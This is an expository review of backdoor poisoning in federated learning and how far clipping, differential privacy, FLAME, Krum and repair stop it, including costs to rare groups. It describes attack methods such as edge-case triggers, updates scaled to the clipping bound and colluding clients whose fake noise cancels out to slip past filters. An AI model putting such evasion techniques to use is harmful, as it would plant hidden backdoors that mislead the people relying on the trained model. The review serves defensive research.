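Głuch and colleagues let the attacker choose the inputs. Their defender trains a model with an error rate of at most ε and can raise an alarm about a batch of inputs. It must not raise the alarm on ordinary batches, and on any batch from the attacker it must either raise the alarm or make errors on at most a fraction 7ε of the inputs. They prove that such a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension, even against an attacker with unlimited computation.

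That guarantee applies to batches, though. With ε at 1%, the defence may miss errors on up to 7% of a batch, so an attacker could include one photograph of a Southwest plane among 99 ordinary pictures without the defence flagging the batch.

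## Do clipping and differential privacy hold up in wider tests and in deployed systems?

In wider tests, clipping usually stops attackers who attack only once or who target common inputs. It works much less well against attackers who take part round after round and use a trigger or rare inputs. Adding noise lowers backdoor success further, but enough noise to make a large difference usually reduces accuracy. Deployed systems provide little evidence either way, because a model with good accuracy and privacy figures can still have a backdoor.

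### Clipping, weak noise and full privacy compared

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compared clipping and weak differential privacy with two methods that give real privacy guarantees. In central differential privacy, a trusted server adds enough noise for user-level privacy. In the paper's version of local differential privacy, each client limits the effect of every training example and adds noise during its own training. This protects single examples instead of whole clients, so the ε values of the two methods are not directly comparable.

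One attacker took part in each of 300 rounds. On handwritten digits (24 clients a round), the attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the picture 0. On CIFAR-10 (ten clients a round), it labelled red cars as cats. On Reddit posts (about ten clients a round), it chose the last word of three sentences about London. On tweets (about 100 clients a round), it taught the model that "I feel great" is negative. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, then main-task accuracy where the text reports it, then the setting.

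| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88%, 92% | 90%, 84% | 78–83%, about 20% | 95%, 80% |
| Clipping | 7%, 90% (bound 3) | 26%, unchanged (bound 10) | 60–70%, 20% (bound 10) | 43%, unchanged (bound 15) |
| Weak | 16%, 90% (bound 5, noise 0.025) | 14%, little changed (bound 10, noise 0.012) | 55–60%, 17% (bound 10, noise 0.015) | 35% (bound 15, noise 0.01) |
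| Local | 10%, 62–69% (ε = 3) | 10%, 67% (ε = 2.5) | 43–55%, 15% (ε = 1.7) | 20%, 58% (ε = 1.9) |
| Central | 6%, 78% (ε = 3) | 8%, 78% (ε = 2.8) | 39–50%, 16% (ε = 1.2) | 15%, 55% (ε = 2.2) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both differentially private methods defend better than clipping or weak noise. On the digits, this depends on the clipping bound. A bound of 5 left the attack with a 37% success rate, which makes the private methods look much better. But a bound of 3 reduced the rate to 7%, and central differential privacy improved on that by only one point while lowering accuracy by 12 points.

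Differential privacy with a looser guarantee could do worse than clipping alone. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 48% under central privacy with ε = 6, compared with 26% under clipping. Central privacy includes clipping, so this is surprising unless the private runs used a looser clipping bound or differed in some other setting. Either way, ε alone is a poor guide to how well a method stops backdoors.

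On the Reddit data, accuracy fell from 20% to 16%, a loss of a fifth of the model's correct predictions, though Naseri and colleagues describe it as very small. The backdoor still worked in 39–50% of cases. The tweet task has only two possible answers, so a model with 55% accuracy does little better than random guessing. The backdoor's low success rate on that task may be partly because the model learned little from any participant.

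The formal guarantee doesn't explain these results, so the case for the private methods depends on the measurements. With ε = 3, the guarantee allows a single client to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 20. The usual calculation of ε also assumes that the server picks clients at random, but in these tests an attacker took part in every round.

In a second set of tests, Naseri and colleagues increased the number of attackers. When 50 of 100 clients attacked the digit model in every round, a clipping bound of 5 reduced backdoor success from 98% to 47%. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 10 reduced it only from 85% to 68%. Central differential privacy did better against ten attackers, reducing success from 67% to 20% on the digit task and from 58% to 30% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy of about 80% on both.

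Another weakness of local differential privacy is that dishonest clients can leave out the noise. When they did, backdoors succeeded more often than with no defence, presumably because the noise weakened only the honest clients' contributions.

### A bound that follows the honest updates

The bounds in these tests ranged from 3 to 15, and Sun and colleagues had left open how an operator should choose one. Lycklama and colleagues recommend the rule they tested, which resets the bound each round to 1.5 times the median update length. Honest updates get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound would let attackers send updates that are increasingly long compared with honest ones. The server can use the lengths that clients report without checking them, because the median stays within the range of honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients misreport.

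With one attacker in every round, a fixed bound of 1 stopped a backdoor on ordinary 7s, and a bound of 5 stopped one on green cars in CIFAR-10. Bounds of 10 and 30 were too loose, while bounds of 0.1 and 1 slowed training. The median rule, which gave bounds of 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, stopped both backdoors without slowing training. But its multiplier still needs tuning, and an operator can't tell whether the resulting bound stops a backdoor unknown to the operator.

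The rule can fail when there are more attackers. Backdoor success on ordinary 7s was close to zero when two of 30 clients were attackers but above 50% when eight were. On green cars, it was low with two attackers among 40 clients and above 50% with 20.

Sun and colleagues also suspected that an attacker might do better by planning several rounds ahead. Lycklama and colleagues tested an attacker who simulated future rounds before choosing an update, and another who changed only weights that honest clients rarely change. Under a suitable clipping bound, neither did much better than ordinary projected gradient descent, and all three attacks failed on common inputs. Clipping also removed much of the advantage of model poisoning. Attackers who could only supply false data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor success of attackers who controlled their own training.

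The rule still failed to stop backdoors that used images of Swedish 7s and Southwest planes. Lycklama and colleagues argue that any norm bound tight enough to stop such backdoors would also keep the model from learning honest clients' rare examples.

### Enforcing the bound on hidden updates

Under secure aggregation, the server has to enforce the bound on updates that it can't read. In the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each client sends a commitment to every weight change. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. For a weight change a and a random number r, the main part of the commitment is gᵃhʳ, where g and h are public. Multiplying two of these gives

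gᵃhʳ · gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ

which is a commitment to the sum. The server can therefore add up the updates without opening any of them.

To show that its update is short enough, a client also commits to the square of each weight change and proves that the squares add up to less than M². But the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, so a large change could pass this check. If it wrapped at 100, for example, a change of 10 would have a square of 100, which would count as 0. The client must therefore also prove that each change is smaller than M.

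For a model with 262,000 weights, each client took 157 seconds to make the proofs on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slower one, and sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without encryption. The time and the data sent both grow in proportion to the number of weights. The word predictor that Naseri and colleagues used on Reddit has ten million weights, so each client would need about 1.7 hours on the fast machine and send nearly 3 gigabytes in every round.

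A faster version limits each weight change separately and checks only a random sample. If 0.5% of the changes break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss all the violations once in 100 million attempts. This version cut the time for 262,000 weights from 154 seconds to 9 but saved hardly any bandwidth. Its limit also differs from the one in the backdoor tests, which applied to the length of the whole update.

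The checks would be much more efficient if clients could split their data between several servers that don't collude. But companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

### Filtering first, so that less noise is needed

In its basic form, *FLAME* doesn't hide clients' updates from the server. The server compares the directions of the updates and keeps a cluster containing more than half of the clients. Multiplying an update by 30 doesn't change its direction, so scaling doesn't help an attacker pass this filter. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates and finally adds noise in proportion to that median.

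One test used a system that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were attackers. The table shows the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Standard deviation of noise | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
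| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor only when there was enough of it to ruin the model. After filtering and clipping, an amount of noise that had no effect on its own stopped the backdoor without reducing accuracy.

The pattern was similar on other data. Against a scaled-up attack on CIFAR-10, clipping and noise without filtering reduced backdoor success from 81.9% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.9%. FLAME also reduced backdoor success to 0%, with 91.9% accuracy. On Reddit posts, clipping and noise resulted in 14% backdoor success and 18.9% accuracy, compared with 0% backdoor success and 22.3% accuracy for FLAME.

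*FLAME* also offers a theorem on how much noise is enough. It treats a model as free of backdoors if training was (ε, δ)-differentially private, and sets the standard deviation of the noise on each weight at

σ = (S / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

where S is the median length of the updates. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.8 times S. The CIFAR-10 network has about 2.7 million weights, so the total length of the noise would be about 8,000 times that of a typical update, and no model could work with that. Even noise ten times as long as a typical update would correspond to ε of about 800 in this formula, and a guarantee with such a large ε rules out nothing. The proof also covers only linear models. The case for FLAME therefore depends on its experiments.

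### Attackers who know the defence

In its own tests, FLAME stopped attackers who tried to evade its clustering, for instance by varying the amount of false data between clients. Fenaux and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before sending malicious ones. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and counted how many dishonest clients it took to break each defence.

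In the table, "repair" means further training on 2,000 trusted images. The Multi-Metrics filter scores updates by three distance measures and keeps the best 30%. Where the attack failed even with eight dishonest clients, the figures shown are for eight clients.

| Defence | Dishonest clients needed | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
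| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Repair | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Clipping and repair | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum and repair | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME and repair | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics and repair | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

The clipping result doesn't depend on the attacker's unusual knowledge, because the dishonest client only had to know the bound and scale its update up to that length, which Sun and colleagues had also allowed. Fenaux and colleagues found that one such client was enough at any bound that left the model usable. Their attacker made up 5% of each round, compared with 3.3% in Sun and colleagues' main test, and seems to have used triggers, which turn common inputs into rare ones.

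Fenaux and colleagues argue for combining filters with repair based on how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. If a filter catches everything beyond a distance δ₁ and repair removes everything within a distance δ₂, an attacker can succeed only with updates between δ₂ and δ₁. No attack can succeed if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. They conjecture that some pairs of defences meet this condition, and cite the last three rows of the table as evidence.

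Clipping doesn't fit this argument well. A filter discards an update that is too far from the others, but clipping shortens it and still includes it, so the attacker keeps as much influence as the bound allows. This may be why clipping with repair failed against four dishonest clients, while the three filters with repair held against eight. All three filters need access to individual updates, which is a problem for operators who use secure aggregation.

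Fenaux and colleagues appear to use a lenient standard, counting a defence as having held if the backdoor works less than 50% of the time. With Multi-Metrics and repair, the model still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of the attacker's inputs. Simpler attacks with eight dishonest clients mostly succeeded only 3–4% of the time against the same combinations. When clients had less similar data, the three combinations still held by that standard, with backdoor success between 12.6% and 37.9%, but accuracy was only 70–74%.

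The main tests didn't include an edge-case backdoor. Repair would probably be less effective against one, because a small sample of ordinary images is unlikely to contain the rare images needed to correct the model.

### When the clients' noise hides the attack

Li and colleagues found that the noise added for local privacy can hide malicious updates from a filter. They tested six defences that inspect individual updates. In the main tests, 30 clients took part in each round, and six of them were dishonest. The honest clients added noise to protect single training examples.

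They compared three kinds of attacker. A compliant attacker adds the required noise, and a second leaves it out. The third, mentioned earlier as a problem for local privacy, coordinates several clients so that their false noise looks real but cancels out in the sum. The table gives backdoor success on MNIST digits with ε = 5 for four of the six defences. DeepSight compares how the clients' models behave, and FreqFed converts the updates into frequencies and then clusters them.

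| Defence | Compliant | No noise | Cancelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None besides noise | 96.6% | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 99.99% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 99.99% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |

FLAME's filter kept only 2% of the malicious updates that had no noise, but 37% of those with the required noise and 92% of those with cancelling noise. In the last case it kept only 44% of the honest updates, so it helped the attacker.

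The effect of compliance varies by defence, however. FreqFed caught nearly all the compliant attackers at ε = 5 and missed those who left out the noise. When the clients added more noise, at ε = 1, FreqFed also missed the compliant attackers, and backdoor success rose to 60.7%. With less noise, at ε = 10, the cancelling attack was much less well hidden, and its success fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed.

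The first row also shows that local noise alone did little. Li and colleagues' trigger was an 8 × 8 white square, which is much easier to learn than the single white pixel in Naseri and colleagues' test. This probably explains part of the difference between their results. For tweets, Li and colleagues used an edge-case backdoor, which succeeded 99.6% of the time against compliant noise at ε = 5, even though the noisy model got only 59% of ordinary tweets right.

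These findings are not evidence against having a trusted server add the noise. Li and colleagues note that with central client-level privacy and no local noise, attackers have no noise to imitate, and the server can run its filter before adding its own. They set this option aside because it requires clients to trust the server. When they added strong server noise on top of the clients' noise, backdoor success on MNIST fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, close to random guessing among ten digits.

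### From simulations to deployed systems

These tests use a far higher share of attackers than a large deployment is likely to face. Six dishonest clients out of 30 would correspond to two million phones in a network of ten million, and even one in 20 would be 500,000. When Li and colleagues made only 5% of clients dishonest and picked clients at random, the cancelling attack became weaker and less reliable because the dishonest clients were less often in the same round. But in a group of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member is already 5%, so the results of Fenaux and colleagues are a realistic warning for groups of that size.

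Lycklama and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than 5% of the clients in a round, based on earlier research into practical deployments. That research also found norm bounds highly effective against general poisoning, which tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. The finding doesn't apply to backdoors, because an operator will notice when overall accuracy stops improving, and honest clients' data counteract general poisoning on every kind of input, but neither happens with a backdoor on rare inputs.

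Differential privacy also reduces accuracy less in large rounds than in the simulations, because each client moves the average less and the server needs less noise to hide that client's contribution. The accuracy that Naseri and colleagues lost on Reddit, with about ten clients a round, therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a phone company would lose. With much larger rounds, McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 4.6.

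By a rough calculation, such noise could stop an attacker who controls 100 of ten million phones. Suppose the server picks 1,000 phones in each of 5,000 rounds, clips updates at M, and adds noise with a standard deviation of M/1,000 to the average. This noise level is in the range that gives real privacy guarantees. The attacker's phones will be picked about 50 times in total, and their updates can shift the model by up to 50 × M/1,000. Over the same rounds, the noise in the attacker's direction adds up to about √5,000, or 71, times M/1,000, which is enough to mask the attack.

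With 10,000 phones, or 0.1% of the network, the attacker can push about 5,000 times, and the same noise has little effect. With noise at 0.15 of one client's influence, as Sun and colleagues probably used, the noise totals only about 11 × M/1,000, and even the attacker with 100 phones would stand out from it. The calculation assumes that honest clients do nothing to undo the backdoor, which is roughly true for rare inputs. For common inputs, clipping and honest training would stop many of these attacks without any noise.

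Google's Android text-selection models, described by Daly, Eichner and colleagues, show that training with weak noise is practical on real devices, but not that the resulting models resist backdoors. If nobody reports a backdoor in such a model, it could be because nobody attacked it, the attack failed, or nobody tried an input that triggers the backdoor. An operator could learn more by using its own test devices to plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, though the result would apply only to backdoors of that kind.

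Google's newer keyboard design trains on uploaded data inside secure hardware, which removes the need for computationally demanding proofs about each update's length. Attackers can then submit only false data, but that may be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, persistent attackers who used false data were at least half as successful as those who sent false updates when both targeted Swedish 7s and Southwest planes. The two were about equally successful when they targeted images of random noise.

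## Who loses accuracy under these defences?

People with unusual data probably lose the most accuracy, but their losses would barely change average accuracy, which is what most of these experiments report. Suppose 1% of test inputs come from a rare group, and a defence lowers accuracy on that group from 80% to 30%. If nothing else changes, average accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which an operator could easily mistake for chance variation. Sun and colleagues found almost no loss in average accuracy on ordinary digits, but that result doesn't show how well the model classified rare handwriting.

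### Honest clients who resemble attackers

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wang and colleagues divided rare images, photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only in rounds where several honest clients with Southwest images took part. Training on unusual planes moves a model away from the rest whether the labels are right or wrong, so both rules tend to treat these honest clients as outliers too.

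Rules based on error rates have a similar problem. *FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher error than other clients, so a server that gives less weight to high-error clients reduces the influence of both.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues measured how evenly accuracy was spread across clients. A model has accuracy parity if it is equally accurate on every client's data. They used the ratio

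p_min / p_max

where p_min is the model's accuracy on the client it serves worst and p_max its accuracy on the client it serves best. A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy for everyone, and 0 means that the model gets all of some client's examples wrong.

They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 90 clients, who all took part in every round. One honest client also held 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 lacks. The attacker trained on mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row. An equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 images, so the WOW planes made up just over half of the honest client's data. If a model labelled 80% of ordinary images correctly but none of the WOW planes, its accuracy on that client's data would be about 39% and the ratio about 0.49.

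Krum rejected the attacker, but it also rejected the honest client with the WOW planes, so the model did poorly on those planes and the ratio was low. With no defence, the ratio was higher, but the attacker succeeded in inserting the backdoor. The set-up made this conflict about as severe as possible, because the other honest clients had nearly identical data and the unusual one stood out.

We can't learn much about norm clipping from either test, because clipping doesn't reject updates. Wang and colleagues did not test clipping alone for fairness. Their closest test was of weak differential privacy, with the Southwest images again divided between the attacker and ten honest clients. More noise lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary aeroplanes, but lowered it most on the Southwest planes.

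### Was there really no cost?

Wang and colleagues tuned the clipping bound to keep main-task accuracy near 90%. They explained to their reviewers that a stricter bound reduced both backdoor success and main-task accuracy, and sometimes kept the model from converging fully.

This partly confirms Sun and colleagues' claim, since some bounds evidently reduce average accuracy only slightly. But that is unsurprising if an operator chooses the bound to keep average accuracy high. The important question is whether the same bound also stops the backdoor, and it did so on ordinary 7s but not on Swedish 7s. For rare inputs, the reply suggests that clipping can weaken the backdoor only at a bound that also harms performance on the main task.

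A bound that doesn't lower average accuracy may still affect some clients. Sun and colleagues' bound of 3 left most honest updates unchanged but could have shortened the longest ones. These may have come from writers with unusual handwriting or from writers with more images. Wang and colleagues found that clients with more data sent longer updates in the first round. Sun and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model was less accurate on digits from the writers who sent the longest updates.

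### Rare groups under clipping and noise

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this kind of loss directly. Their main tests used centralised training, where differential privacy clips each training example's gradient (the change it would make to the weights). In MNIST, they cut only the number of 8s, from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on 8s was 97% without clipping or noise, 93% with either alone, and 77% with both. Accuracy on 2s, which were still common, fell only from 99% to 98%. If 8s were as rare in use as in this training set, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them would lower average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

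A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The model was worse at 8s, so their gradients were at first longer than those of other digits. Clipping removed this extra length, and the noise was then about as large as what remained. Either clipping or noise alone did less harm, because the clipped gradients could still add up over time without noise, and the unclipped gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise.

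The noise in that test was 0.8 times the clipping bound, far more than in weak differential privacy. Their federated test on Reddit posts is closer to Sun and colleagues' defence and effectively used weak differential privacy, though not under that name. With a bound of 10 and 100 clients per round, one client could move the average by 0.1, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001.

The defended model reached over 18% accuracy after training for at least twice as long as an undefended one, which reached 18.3%. It used a smaller range of words and did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. For people with larger vocabularies it did about as well as the undefended model, and for people with very small ones it did much better. Clipping with very little noise can therefore raise accuracy for some users and lower it for others while the average hardly changes. Bagdasaryan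 and Shmatikov's summary describes a loss for users with bigger vocabularies, but the pattern is more mixed than that.

Accuracy loss depends on gradient size as well as group size. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, review studies in which even a well-represented group lost more accuracy if its examples produced larger gradients. They also tested an earlier suggestion that the accuracy gap between groups disappears when researchers tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of an ordinary one. Tuning could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness, but it didn't reliably remove the gap, and tuning itself leaks some private information.

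Poor tuning can also exaggerate the gap. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks across ten clients, which added noise for privacy, while the server combined their updates using a median. With strong privacy (ε = 1), their first model detected almost no attacks of the rare types, largely because the learning rate was too high for that much noise. After they corrected it, the ratio of the worst to the best detection rate across nine types of attack was 0.205, compared with 0.750 without privacy. The detector found one of only five examples of the rarest type, so finding one more would have nearly doubled the ratio. At ε = 3 it found four or five of them. All these runs used the median, so we can attribute the fall in the ratio to the noise but can't tell whether the median made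 it worse.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical reason to expect unequal losses. In their model, each class has a common feature and a rare one. Their upper bound on the loss that noise causes is proportional, apart from a correction for clipping, to

σ / (γ · u)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, γ is the group's share of the training data and u is the strength of its feature. If two groups have equally strong features but one has a tenth of the other's share, its bound is ten times as high. They also show that the noise makes the model more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adding noise to stop backdoors could therefore reduce adversarial robustness, even though Wang and colleagues' theorem links the two kinds of protection.

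### Why limiting attackers also limits rare clients

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model must memorise some rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He defines the memorisation of an example x with label y as

Pr[label y on x after training with x] − Pr[label y on x after training without x]

If a model labels a photograph of a plane correctly 60% of the time when the photograph is in the training data and 10% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.5.

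In a dataset of n examples, many kinds of input appear only once. Some of these will hardly ever appear again, while others make up about 1/n of all inputs and are worth learning. A learner can't distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to memorise both. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds of input, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

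He also points out that one way to resist poisoning is to limit how much any single example can change any prediction, and that this limits memorisation by the same amount. If the limit is 0.1, that is the most a false label can raise the probability of "truck" for a Southwest plane, and the most a correct label can raise the probability of "aeroplane".

The same reasoning applies to clients. If a certified defence guarantees that no group of five clients can change the label the model gives a certain plane, then five honest clients with the only pictures of such planes can't correct a wrong label either. The model labels the plane correctly only if the other clients' data lead it to do so. Plain norm clipping is less strict, because an honest client who takes part repeatedly can gradually teach the model its rare examples, just as a persistent attacker can plant a backdoor. But any bound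 tight enough to stop the attacker would also hold back the honest client, as Lycklama and colleagues argued.

Smaller groups lose more accuracy. In one of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 kinds of input, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Limiting memorisation to 0.5 raises the error rate by 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

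The argument applies only to labels that a model can't work out from other examples. A model that has seen thousands of ordinary aeroplanes may already recognise many Southwest planes, so an honest client may have less to teach it than an attacker who wants the model to label them "truck", which helps the defender. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets. But Feldman cites his later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, in which removing memorised examples from standard image datasets significantly reduced accuracy.

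### Ways to narrow the gap

Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* that letting the clipping bound follow the size of the updates can make the gap worse. As the model learns common inputs, their gradients shrink, and the bound shrinks with them. Rare inputs still need large corrections, which the smaller bound cuts to almost nothing.

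The rule that Lycklama and colleagues recommend, a bound of 1.5 times the median update length, could have the same problem. Suppose clients are estimating an average. Nine in ten hold the number 0 and one in ten holds 1, so the true average is 0.1. If the current estimate is 0.05, the clients with 0 send an update of −0.05 and the clients with 1 send 0.95. The median length is 0.05, so the bound is 0.075. The clients with 0 pull the estimate down by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the clients with 1 pull it up by only 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075. The estimate moves towards 0, away from the true average. Without clipping, the clients with 1 would have pulled it up by 0.095, and the estimate would have risen. The rule's good results on the main task don't exclude this effect, because average accuracy is a poor test for it.

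Zhao and colleagues' solution is to set a minimum for the bound. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a fixed bound. Their experiments clipped the gradients of individual examples in centralised training and included no attackers. In federated learning, a minimum would also let attackers send relatively long updates late in training, which the median rule is meant to prevent.

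Earlier methods set a separate clipping bound for each group, which requires the server to know each client's group. An attacker could then claim to be in the group with the loosest bound.

Personalisation lets each client train its own copy of the shared model further. The server doesn't clip this training, which stays on the device, so the client with the WOW planes could recover its accuracy. But this wouldn't help people who encounter such planes but have no labelled photographs of them.

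Pretraining on public data reduces how much the model has to learn from clients. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models with differential privacy and came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets. Their private medical classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces even though it also started from a pretrained network.

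The benefit probably depends on whether the public data resemble the private data. Xu and Chen show that private training on top of a pretrained network works less well the more the features of the two datasets differ. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the benefit as unclear for image tasks when the datasets differ widely, though large language models seem to do well even then. Public pictures of Southwest planes are easy to find, and Wang and colleagues downloaded theirs from Google Images, but scans of a rare disease may exist only in a few hospitals' private records.
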